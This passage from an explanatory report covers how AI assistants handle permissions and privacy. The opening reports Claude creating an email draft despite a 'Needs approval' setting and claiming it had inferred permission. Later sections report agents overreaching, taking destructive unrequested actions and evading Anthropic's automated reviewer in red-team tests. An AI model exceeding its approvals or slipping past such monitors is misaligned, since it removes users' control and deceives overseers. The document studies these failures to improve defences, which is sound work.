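The chat version of Claude created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had set that action to "Needs approval". When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. They reproduced the problem at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen a setting whose name implies that Claude will ask first.

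In Cowork, a new task began without the permissions from earlier ones. But permission granted "for this task" lasted as long as the task stayed in the app's history, because reopening the task restored its access to the folder. A warning in Cowork's request to delete files had suggested otherwise. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, users could permanently withdraw access only by uninstalling the app or through the computer's operating system, if it offered a way.

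Anthropic has since changed both the settings and the way Cowork runs. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, as it stood in late November 2026, describes three modes. In Manual mode, an action marked "Needs approval" triggers a request. In Auto mode, it runs without a request unless an automated check flags it as risky, and in Skip mode it runs without a request or that check. Auto is becoming the default on most paid plans. The guide now explains this behaviour, but the label still misleads anyone who reads nothing else. "Ask me if the automatic check finds a risk" would describe Auto mode better.

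Anthropic is gradually adding an "Always ask" setting for individual tools, such as one that sends email, for people who want to be asked every time. The setting applies in every mode, but choosing "Always allow" later, even on a phone, overrides it. It covers only the selected tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking. A user who wants to protect a document therefore has to identify every tool that can reach it.

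Folder access also changed on 6 October, when new Cowork tasks on individual plans began running on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, these tasks can reach only the folders a user has connected, and only while the desktop app is open. Closing the app cuts off all the folders at once. But Anthropic's Cowork guides don't explain how to withdraw access to a single folder, so part of the problem Michael and Roesner found may remain.

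Anthropic's browser extension handles withdrawal of permission better. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes how users can allow one action, always allow actions on a site, or decline. A settings page lists approved sites, lets users revoke each approval, and keeps a history. Even after someone chooses "always", Claude asks before it downloads a file, grants an authorisation, or enters potentially sensitive information into a page. Robb had expected Muse to make this kind of exception.

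An assistant could show the exceptions to a permission next to the button that grants it. If Ana lets her assistant manage bookings on a travel site, the option could read "Allow on this site until 15 May. I'll still ask before sending your passport number or paying." After she selects it, a "Withdraw" link should stay beside the permission.

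## Asking less often through standing rules, prediction and automated review

Even a well-worded request interrupts Ana, and she will probably read the tenth less carefully than the first. Designers have three main ways to settle permissions without asking her each time. With standing rules, she chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for a kind of action, and the software applies her choice to later cases. With prediction, the software learns from her past answers and answers as it predicts she would. With automated review, a second AI model checks each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it. These methods replace Ana's judgment at the moment of disclosure with, respectively, her earlier judgment, an estimate of her judgment, and a company's view of what is dangerous.

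### Rules that users write in advance

In August 2026 Ting Yan compared standing rules with two alternatives in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions over one day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions or data access that the tasks did not call for: phoning the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, and reading the participant's bank transactions and private messages.

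One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 had automated review, in which a language model had already selected the actions that could run automatically, and participants answered prompts about the rest. The remaining 35 people first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

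| Average result | Asked every time | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules removed about 40% of the prompts, and the assistant still completed nearly all the required actions. But after statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). That is about 1.4 extra unrequested actions per person. The 14.5-point gap between rules and automated review was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules did not reliably save time, because people had to write them first. They could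 save time over weeks of use, since people write their rules once and avoid prompts every day.

Most of the rules deferred the decision, as participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and their "ask" rules prompted them about the other 199. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when prompted.

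The private information rule is the clearest case. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing participants needed. Ten people chose it, two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". Those 23 then approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their bank transactions or messages. They couldn't have known in advance that every such request would be unnecessary, and someone who may want help with a bank statement next week has a reason to avoid "never". If all 35 had chosen "never" here and decided everything else as they did, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, still less than the group that was asked every time.

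The experiment doesn't show why people with rules approved so many of the requests that reached them. Part of the difference may be that participants who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so those prompts went only to more permissive participants. But that can't account for the lower share of overreach blocked overall, since that share includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Participants may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous requests.

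Fewer prompts didn't make people visibly more careful. The automated review group answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and refused slightly less of the overreach. The study took only about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire of prompts, and the results can't show how people would respond after weeks of prompts.

Yan was the study's only author, and the assignment to groups was partly non-random. After the first 100 submissions, all new recruits went to the rules group, where they made up 19 of the 35 members. When Yan analysed only the 94 people recruited before that, the rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group asked every time, so the late recruits don't explain the result. The greater weakness is that participants had nothing at stake, and people may guard their real bank account more closely than an imaginary one.

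The four categories were also very broad. Three of them contained both wanted and unwanted actions, so "allow" would have permitted overreach and "never" would have blocked useful work. The "never" rules did block 11 required actions. The experiment is good evidence against broad rules with an "ask" option between "allow" and "never", but it didn't test narrow rules.

### Rules that settle something

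Ana's rules should cover something narrower than "sending information". "Never put health details in text for colleagues" would have prevented the worst mistake in her errand, and "Send my patient number to the clinic and nobody else" would remove an unnecessary prompt. Each rule names a recipient as well as a type of information, so Ana can decide these cases in advance.

Few people will think of such rules unprompted. Yan suggests that the software could look for patterns in repeated decisions and propose a rule for the user to confirm. If Ana repeatedly approves messages to the clinic, the assistant could offer to allow messages to that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. This resembles the bounded choices in Conleash, but it starts from several decisions instead of one. Before Ana selects "ask", the interface could also list typical actions she would be asked about and estimate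 how often that would happen.

A rule also depends on software recognising which actions the rule covers. Alongside the experiment, Yan built a program that uses a language model to label what each tool can do, based on the tool's description. In a simulation, "never" rules based on these labels missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Referring the least certain labels to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The labels in the main experiment were more reliable because a researcher had checked each one by hand. A rule is safer when it refers to something ordinary software can check exactly, such as a recipient's address or the digits of a passport number. A rule about "health details" needs a model's judgment and will sometimes fail.

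### Predicting the user's answer

Prediction spares users the work of writing rules, an idea that comes from research on phones. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) gave 131 people a modified version of Android that recorded their phone use for about a month. It occasionally asked whether they would have allowed an app's recent access to data such as their location or call history. They would have blocked 60% of these requests. Android's own method, which was to ask once when an app first requested a type of data and then reuse the answer, matched participants' stated preferences about 85% of the time.

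The reused answers often failed because circumstances had changed. Someone may share their location with a map while looking at it, but not while it runs out of sight. The researchers therefore trained a model on whether the app was visible, which other app was on the screen, and how the person had answered in similar situations. The system would apply the model's prediction when confidence was high and prompt the user otherwise. After 12 prompts, the predictions matched 96.8% of participants' answers. Apps on participants' phones could request sensitive data about every 15 seconds, so an error rate of 3.2% would still mean almost eight mistakes an hour.

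Phones are also an easier case than assistants. In this study, 53% of participants gave nearly the same answer whatever the circumstances, which made their answers easy to predict, and the model had to handle only ten kinds of access. An assistant keeps encountering new types of data and tools.

Wu and colleagues designed a predictor for that situation. Their 205 participants trained an imaginary personal assistant by deciding whether it could share particular pieces of data with particular tools. The predictor combines each person's past choices with those of similar people:

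1. A language model receives the user's earlier decisions, including what the user had asked for, the tool, the type of data and the answer. It also receives the user's age group, education, experience with AI and attitude to privacy.
2. A separate program compares decisions across all participants, much as a film service recommends what viewers with similar tastes enjoyed. If people who usually answer as Ana does refuse to give a tax tool their Social Security number, the program predicts that she would refuse as well.
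3. The language model receives the confident predictions from step 2 as extra examples, then predicts whether the user would share the data and gives a confidence score.

The two parts fill each other's gaps. Comparing users doesn't help with a type of data that nobody has decided on yet, but a language model can reason from related cases. Other people's choices can supplement a new user's short history.

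The predictor that combined the user's own history with other users' choices was right 85.1% of the time, only slightly more often than with the user's history alone (84.4%) or other users' choices alone (83.3%). Accuracy was 66.9% with no history of the user's decisions and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier tasks. The most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 25.9% of decisions.

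Those percentages are easier to judge as mistakes per 100 decisions. In the test data, participants wanted to share in about 69 of every 100 decisions and to withhold in about 31. The first row of the table shows what would happen if the assistant shared everything.

| Method | Decides alone | Asks the user | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100 | 0 | 31 unwanted disclosures |
| Predict with no history | 100 | 0 | 9 unwanted disclosures, 24 wrong refusals |
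| Predict with full history | 100 | 0 | 5 unwanted disclosures, 10 wrong refusals |
| Predict with full history, only when confident | 26 | 74 | 1 or 2 of either kind |

For a new user, the predictor makes slightly more mistakes than sharing everything would, but they are less serious because Ana can correct a refusal but can't undo a disclosure. Even with a full history, it makes five unwanted disclosures in every 100 decisions, which is too many for passport numbers and diagnoses. The cautious version makes few mistakes, but Ana would still have to answer about eight of her eleven prompts.

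The confident predictions are also likely to be the ones Ana needs least. The predictor was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, 71% of the time about driving licence numbers and 59% of the time about payment details. People disagree most about sharing identity and payment data, so other users' choices predict Ana's poorly for those types of data. Most of the errors were refusals. The predictor withheld payment details in 87.5% of the cases where participants would have shared them, so an assistant that relied on it would often fail to book Ana's flight.

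These tests also used only the decisions that participants wanted to make permanent. Participants could answer "always share" or "never share", or they could answer for one occasion and tell the assistant to ask again next time. About 45% of the answers were permanent. For the other 55%, participants had asked to be consulted again, so a predictor that answered for them would go against their wishes even if it guessed correctly.

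### What past approvals record

A predictor's accuracy is how often it agrees with the user, and users can be wrong. Software that perfectly predicted the answers of the people in Yan's experiment who answered every prompt would be 100% accurate and still allow 40% of the overreach. People in Wu and colleagues' study also made mistakes, and they overshared far more than they undershared. About nine in ten allowed unnecessary sharing in at least 15% of the requests they saw.

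Approvals from everyday use may be an even worse guide, because they can reflect fatigue instead of preference. Wu's participants answered 20 questions in one sitting, after the researchers had deliberately made them think about privacy, whereas Ana will answer many of her prompts while doing something else. Wijesekera and colleagues warned that repeatedly asking about the same kind of access could habituate users and make their answers less reliable as training data. Salerno's team gives designers similar advice about agents, as described earlier.

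Prediction can also reinforce careless approvals. If Ana approves a few calendar entries by reflex, a predictor may infer that she doesn't mind colleagues reading about her clinic. The assistant then shares similar entries without her approval, so she gets no further chance to correct the mistake.

This objection applies to learning from clicks, but designers have better evidence available. Refusals, corrections and undone actions all took Ana some effort, so they are probably better evidence of her preferences than quick approvals. So are answers she gave in the settings when nothing was interrupting her. The software could give these more weight and ignore approvals that came within a second of the prompt or near the end of a long series, though none of these studies tested that. It could also avoid much of the danger by proposing a rule instead of acting on its own prediction. A prompt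 such as "You've sent your patient number to the clinic four times. Always allow this?" gives Ana one chance to think about a rule that the software would otherwise infer from her approvals without her noticing.

Users need a way to undo what the software has learned. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents, mostly from academic papers, and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. Two others updated their rules based on users' decisions but gave users no way to prevent or reverse the updates.

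### A second model that allows or blocks

Automated review checks an agent's actions without relying on Ana's habits. In Claude's auto mode, a second model compares each action it reviews with the user's request and a list of dangerous kinds of action, then allows or blocks it. Anthropic's engineers gave this model the user's messages and the agent's actions but removed the agent's explanations, so that a plausible excuse couldn't influence the decision. A fast, deliberately overcautious check clears most actions, and a slower one reviews the rest. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

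In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for this review in Claude Code. The review blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones from Anthropic employees' work. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%. The review also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

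At these rates, if five actions in every 1,000 are dangerous, as in the earlier example, the review would stop about four of them and about four harmless ones. About half of its blocks would be mistakes because dangerous actions are so rare. But there would be only about eight blocks instead of 1,000 prompts, and the agent can usually recover from a mistaken block without involving the user.

The missed cases matter more for privacy than one would expect from their number. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up some work but had not mentioned the destructive step the agent chose. Ana's instruction to move a meeting could cause the same error, because it authorises the change to the calendar but not the explanation that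 the assistant adds.

In Anthropic's August test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%) and allowed 116. Testers refused only six of those 116, so also asking them about every command auto mode allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

Evidence from work outside the test is weaker but consistent with the test results. Among the flagged work sessions described earlier, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a severely harmful, unrequested action, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. People may use the two modes for different kinds of work, so the automated review may not explain the whole difference.

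### From programming to everyday errands

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This extends the method from programmers to people with errands like Ana's. The company says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data are specific to Claude Code.

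Automated review that works well on commands may not work as well on personal disclosures. Deleting a live database is dangerous whoever owns it, but a calendar entry that mentions a clinic can be harmless for one person and damaging for another. The entry may also go to colleagues whom the system has good reason to treat as trusted. To catch it, the reviewing model would need information showing who can read the entry and that Ana would mind.

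The closest evidence on everyday errands comes from the automated review group in Yan's experiment, where the reviewing model was a version of Claude, though not auto mode. It flagged all seven overreach actions and three actions that the tasks required: throwing away a promotional email, deleting a duplicate itinerary and booking the airport ride. Seven actions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the model evidently could recognise ordinary overreach. However, flagged actions went to participants as prompts, so 46% of the overreach still went ahead.

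If the system had blocked all ten flagged actions, it would have stopped every overreach action, but Ana's counterpart would have had no ride to the airport. How a product handles a flagged action may therefore matter as much as how well it flags. Refusing works for actions the task doesn't need, such as posting about the trip. The product should ask the user about the ride, because the task can't succeed without it. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve a few kinds of action, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants that has to leave the mode or do it themselves.

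### The argument about transparency

Michael and Roesner object that users often can't properly see or control an automated reviewer. For example, when Claude didn't ask for approval despite the "Needs approval" setting, users couldn't turn that behaviour off without removing access to the tool. They argue that any permission system for agents must disclose when and how it uses a language model to make decisions.

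The usual reply is that tired humans do worse. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about the security of AI agents, accepted this on his weblog the day after the August results appeared. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He preferred agents that have no access to data or tools that could cause harm, which is consistent with the advice to remove the event before designing a prompt for it.

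Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, devised artificial cases meant to defeat the review. After Anthropic strengthened the review, the share of these cases it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Yan also cites a stress test by Ji and colleagues, in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous. People often give ambiguous instructions, so this weakness could matter more in daily use than in a test of obviously dangerous commands.

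On the evidence so far, the reply is right that automated review protects people better than prompts they barely read. But the complaint about transparency remains, because even an accurate reviewer can leave users unable to find out what it decided for them. An assistant could provide both protection and transparency by using automated review, showing when it is on, listing what it allowed and blocked, giving a reason for each block, and letting Ana turn it off for particular kinds of data.

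Claude Code already has part of this. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the status bar shows which mode is active, and users can switch modes with a keystroke. Users' own rules take priority over auto mode, so an "ask" rule still produces a prompt, and a "deny" rule blocks the action in every mode. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and doesn't replace review on sensitive operations. By late November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive use, except in organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health information. Sessions in those organisations start with manual approval unless someone has chosen otherwise. A person discussing their own illness with an assistant doesn't get this exception unless they know to set it.

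### Dividing the work

The three methods work best when combined in the right order. "Never" rules should come first, because ordinary software can enforce many of them exactly and no later approval should override them by accident. Narrow "allow" rules can then approve familiar disclosures. Automated review checks whatever remains, including actions whose danger Ana couldn't judge herself. Prediction is the least dependable of the three for sensitive data, so it is best used to suggest new rules and settle minor preferences.

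With standing rules, prediction or automated review, an agent's access to data should not count as an instruction to use it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a permission system should separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep its limits in place when the agent changes its plan. They found that people also care whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Any decision the software makes without asking Ana should therefore appear in a record that names the data, the recipient and the rule, prediction or review that allowed it.

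Some decisions still need her because she has information that the software lacks. In her errand, only she can say whether the flight's price is acceptable and whether she expected the hotel to ask for a photo of her passport. The table lists other such decisions.

| Method | Where it suits Ana | Where it doesn't | What must still reach her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | Repeated disclosures she can describe exactly, such as her patient number going to the clinic | Broad categories that mix wanted and unwanted actions | A new recipient or type of data, and any "never" rule that stops the task |
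| Prediction | Minor preferences with a long history, such as sharing her hobbies with an events guide | Payment details, identity documents and anything in her first weeks of use | Every uncertain case, and each proposed rule before it takes effect |
| Automated review | Frequent technical actions, such as changing or deleting files | Disclosures that are harmful only because of her circumstances | Payments, sensitive disclosures to a recipient she hasn't approved, and a block that leaves the task unfinished |

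## Checking that the control users feel is control they have

Ana can now set standing rules, delete memories, approve plans and read a record of what her assistant sent. Asking her how much control she feels she has would tell a company very little about whether these controls work. In Li, Xiao and Li's interview experiment, the group that protected itself far better felt hardly more in control. Participants in Yan's permission experiment rated their control highly in every condition, including the one in which they let most of the overreach through. Feeling in control can even leave people worse off by affecting how much they disclose.

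### More control, more disclosure

*Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 132 students answered a 40-question survey for what they thought was a new campus networking site. Some questions were intrusive, and students could skip any question. The researchers told 67 students that the site would publish every profile, and the other 65 that it would publish a random half. The lottery halved the risk that anyone would see an answer, but it also meant that students no longer decided whether their answers were published. Students who faced the lottery answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% for those who expected certain publication.

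Students in the lottery group wrote about as much as the other students in reply to open-ended questions, and they held back most on the intrusive ones. This suggests that they weren't just making less effort because their profile might never appear.

The second experiment, with 200 new students, found the same effect and also varied the audience. When a lottery decided publication, students answered fewer intrusive questions if teaching staff could read the profiles. The audience mattered less when publication was certain. It isn't clear whether it mattered at all in that case, because the published test statistic and p-value don't match.

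The third experiment gave people more control instead of less. It asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. For one group, answering a question also gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. A second group could tick one box to allow publication of all their answers, and a third had a separate box for each question. If students left a box empty, the researchers would not publish the answers it covered.

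The share of questions that students answered and allowed the researchers to publish was about 25 percentage points higher with one box, and 36 points higher with a box for each question, than with no boxes. Everyone who had the single box ticked it, so it kept nothing private. A fourth group had the single box plus separate boxes for gender, age and country of birth, which make a person easier to identify. Everyone in that group ticked every box.

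Brandimarte and colleagues think people focus on the decision to release information and forget that they can't control what others do with it afterwards. When Ana approves a disclosure, she decides whether the airline gets her passport number, but not how long the airline keeps it.

The extra disclosure can cancel out the protection. Suppose new privacy controls stop 10% of the sensitive details Ana tries to send, but reassure her enough that she tries to send 25% more. For every 100 details she used to send, she now tries to send 125, and about 112 get through. The controls would have to stop 20% to bring that number back to 100.

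One reason for caution is that a lottery makes publication less predictable as well as less controllable, so the results may reflect a dislike of uncertainty. The third experiment avoids that problem, but its students had no later chance to regret their answers. Brandimarte and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no objective standard for judging who revealed too much. Someone who shares more because they can choose what to share may be better off.

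The same team repeated the first result. *Is Privacy Controllable?* (2019) reviews similar evidence that people share more willingly when they feel more in control, and that feedback about who sees their location makes them more comfortable sharing it. Even an honest record of Ana's disclosures might therefore encourage her to disclose more. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) uses the effect as one of 11 tests of whether simulated users behave like people, but a simulation can't confirm that the effect holds for real users of assistants.

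### How the layout changes the answer

The number of people who agree to something is also a poor measure of control, because it depends heavily on where the buttons are. The best evidence comes from cookie banners, the notices in which websites ask visitors to accept tracking. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) varied the design of these notices in a field experiment with 40 people. Removing the refusal button from the first screen, so that visitors had to open another screen to refuse, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Whether the notice was a banner or blocked the whole page made no difference.

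In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments on cookie consent notices with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people responded to a notice in the lower left of the screen than elsewhere. Preselected choices and highlighted buttons had a large effect on what people accepted. When visitors had to turn on each kind of cookie themselves, only about 0.1% turned on all of them. Many visitors never touched the notice, so this doesn't mean everyone else objected. But when a company preselects the boxes, a high consent rate mostly reflects the company's choice.

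Nouwens and colleagues also found that putting more detailed choices on the first screen lowered consent by 8 to 20 points, whereas detailed choices increased disclosure in the student survey. The two results are compatible. Cookie choices offer visitors little and make accepting everything more work, while the students had agreed to take part in a survey and could reassure themselves by ticking boxes. Adding controls can evidently raise or lower disclosure, so a designer has to check what people end up sharing.

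An assistant could easily use the same tricks. A prompt that asks "Remember this to help you better?" with the buttons "Yes" and "Settings" hides the option to refuse on another screen. This design does less harm if the assistant treats no reply as a no, as Chrome's newest notification prompt does. It does the most harm when memory is already on and the prompt is only a notice, because ignoring it then counts as agreeing.

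### What 30 AI products let users control

In October 2026, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, audited 30 AI assistants and agent platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, from 18 companies. They read the companies' privacy policies, help pages and developer documents, and found 788 settings and actions that stop or limit something. The table shows how many products document some of the main types of control. The totals vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

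| What a user, administrator or developer can do | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 |
| Limit which apps, sites and files an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before an agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Withdraw an agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |
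| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 |

Products more often let users restrict what an agent does than what the company does with their data. Someone who approves every tool call may feel in control but have no way to stop the company's staff from reading the conversation. Permission prompts show Ana the airline and the hotel, but the company that runs the assistant receives all the data they receive and more. Research on permissions has a similar gap. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, and only one addressed the possibility that users might want to keep data from the agent's own provider.

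Restraining an agent beforehand also seems easier than removing it. Nineteen products document a way to require approval, but only 11 document a way to withdraw the agent's access and clear what it was working on.

The audit's researchers viewed the documents from the United States and could have missed settings that appear only after login, under business contracts or in other countries. They used a language model to find pages, then checked the pages themselves. A missing opt-out means only that they found no documented way for a user to prevent the company from selling data or its staff from reading chats, not that either happens. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each account for three of the 30 products, so the products aren't all independent cases.

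### Settings that do less than they seem to

Kochar and colleagues recorded whether companies document a control, but not whether it works. Many of the documented controls are hard to interpret. The documentation gave the default state for only 40% of the 788 settings and actions, and for 19% of opt-outs that require a request to the company. Ana won't know whether she needs to change a setting if she can't tell whether it is on.

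Names like "temporary" and "incognito" can also mislead, because most people would expect such a chat to disappear when they close it. Kochar and colleagues found that Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours, Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days. Private options can also have exceptions. If someone turns off Gemini's activity setting and then submits feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats and may use them to improve Gemini. Users need to learn this at the feedback button.

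Opt-outs are even weaker when one agent passes a job to another. Suppose Ana's assistant asks a travel company's agent to arrange her trip, and that agent sends her name and dates to a hotel's agent. Ana deals only with her own assistant and may not know that the others exist. Most companies in the audit connect agents to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and some connect agents to one another through the Agent2Agent protocol. Neither has a field for privacy preferences, so the travel company's and hotel's agents can receive her data without her request not to share it for advertising.

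Kochar and colleagues built eight working examples to show that privacy preferences could travel with the data, attached to each message. In one, an agent researches a phone on eight publishers' websites. Publishers that honour the preference stop logging the visit, but the assistant's provider still has a log of which sites the agent consulted and what it asked them. In another, a search tool still infers facts about the user's health and finances but no longer saves them. Telling these users that their privacy preference is "on" would be accurate, but they could wrongly assume that nobody has a record of the visits or that the tool has stopped making inferences.

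Permissions can also come to cover things nobody had in mind when they agreed. In one example, a user gives a work assistant access to files and web search. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks the user's behaviour. Without a further check, the assistant can use both immediately. The researchers' version records what the user agreed to at the start and leaves new kinds of tool off until the user approves them.

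Checking a control end to end means tracing what happens to the data after someone uses the control. A tester can tell an assistant about an invented illness, delete that information, and then look for it in later chats, email drafts, reopened tasks and any connected tool. If the data is stored on the user's own device, this test can be fairly conclusive. If it is on a company's servers, the user has to trust the company's claim that it was deleted, so the company's engineers or an outside auditor has to inspect the logs, backups and training data.

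Investigators need a detailed log to find out which agent disclosed Ana's diagnosis, but that log may contain the diagnosis too. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping audit records in layers, restricting access, and retaining routine data and evidence of an incident for different periods. Ana could see "Health detail sent to six colleagues" in her history, while only an authorised investigator could open the text that was sent.

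### When the law requires a question

Sometimes a quiet notice isn't enough because the law requires a person to agree. The United States mostly relies on posted privacy notices. Solove (2024) explains in *Murky Consent* that people count as having agreed if they keep using the service or don't opt out. The GDPR, by contrast, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

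However, the GDPR doesn't require consent for every use of personal data. Consent is one of six legal grounds, and another is that the use is necessary for a contract with the person. If Ana lives in the EU and asks for a plane ticket, the companies involved probably don't need separate consent to pass her name to the airline. A permission prompt may still be a good idea, but the designer can add one where it helps Ana instead of at every step for legal reasons.

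Her clinic letter falls under a stricter rule. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data and other special categories of data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and needing the data for a contract isn't one of them. For the company behind a general-purpose assistant, the most likely exception is explicit consent, which requires a clear statement such as "Yes, use my health details to arrange this appointment". A status line or a setting that is on by default wouldn't be enough.

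Consent also has to be specific. In joint guidance issued through the European Data Protection Board, European data protection authorities expect a separate opt-in for each purpose. Ana's agreement to let the assistant read the letter to find her appointment number doesn't allow the company to train a model on it. The authorities recognise that people who receive many requests a day stop reading them, but leave companies to find a solution. One lawful solution is to use data for fewer purposes. For example, a company that never trains models on medical documents doesn't need to ask for consent to do so.

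The EU is now trying to reduce the number of consent requests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would change the GDPR and the cookie rules. It would let people set a signal once in their browser instead of answering each website's request. The member states have dropped the signal from their version. noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, expects Europeans to make billions of extra clicks a year as a result. According to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* (2026), 19 digital rights groups asked lawmakers in September to keep the Commission's plan.

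The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that websites would no longer need consent for cookies that provide a service, measure audiences or keep a device secure. Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) that a site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. None of this is law yet. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions have to negotiate a joint text.

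The cookie changes would do little about an agent's prompts, although an assistant could adopt the four-month wait voluntarily. Another part of the Council's text matters more for assistants because it would state in the GDPR that companies may develop and run AI on the ground of "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. Many companies already rely on this ground, but its use for training is disputed. If the change passes, more people will depend on finding a training opt-out, and 11 of the 29 products in the audit didn't document one.

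California, by contrast, will require every browser to include Global Privacy Control from 2027, a setting that lets people tell websites not to sell or share their data. Solove doubts that software could automate most privacy decisions, because they depend on context, but a blanket refusal is easy to automate. Ana could use the setting to keep her data from advertisers, but not to decide which colleagues may learn about her clinic.

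### Whether consent can carry the load

The dispute behind these rules is about how much privacy protection should depend on individual decisions at all. Solove argues that most privacy consent is a fiction, because people can't predict what algorithms will infer from their data and thousands of organisations would have to ask them. Making each request more thorough tires people further. Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, writes that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent in large numbers because it protects people so little. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, wants regulators to count the burden of consent requests on individuals, as they count the burden of regulation on firms.

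Solove would keep consent but let it give companies only a weak and limited permission, subject to four duties: to obtain consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and not expose them to unreasonable risk. He accepts that some people gladly trade data for discounts or want services to track their location, and that a government deciding all such matters would be too controlling.

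In *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, Bougiakiotis (2026) argues for abolishing consent, partly because he rejects the assumption that sharing data mainly concerns the person who shares it. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) would keep consent but make companies prove that people understood what they agreed to. They point out that employers already test understanding in online ethics training, so the method is affordable.

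Assistants make the case for duties stronger. Matt Robb clicked "always allow" before Muse gave a stranger his address. If consent were enough, that click would make the disclosure acceptable. Under Solove's duty to respect reasonable expectations, Meta would also have to consider whether sellers expect a check before a buyer gets their address, and many probably do. Duties can also protect people who never see a prompt, and they suit the company's own uses of data, which Ana knows least about. She can't sensibly judge now whether a reviewer should read her conversation in three months.

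But fixed rules would fail some of the people they are meant to protect. A ban on remembering health details would spare Ana some embarrassment, but most of the disabled people Taheri and colleagues interviewed liked not having to explain their needs again. Fixed rules also can't account for what only Ana knows, such as whether her manager has already heard about her kidneys.

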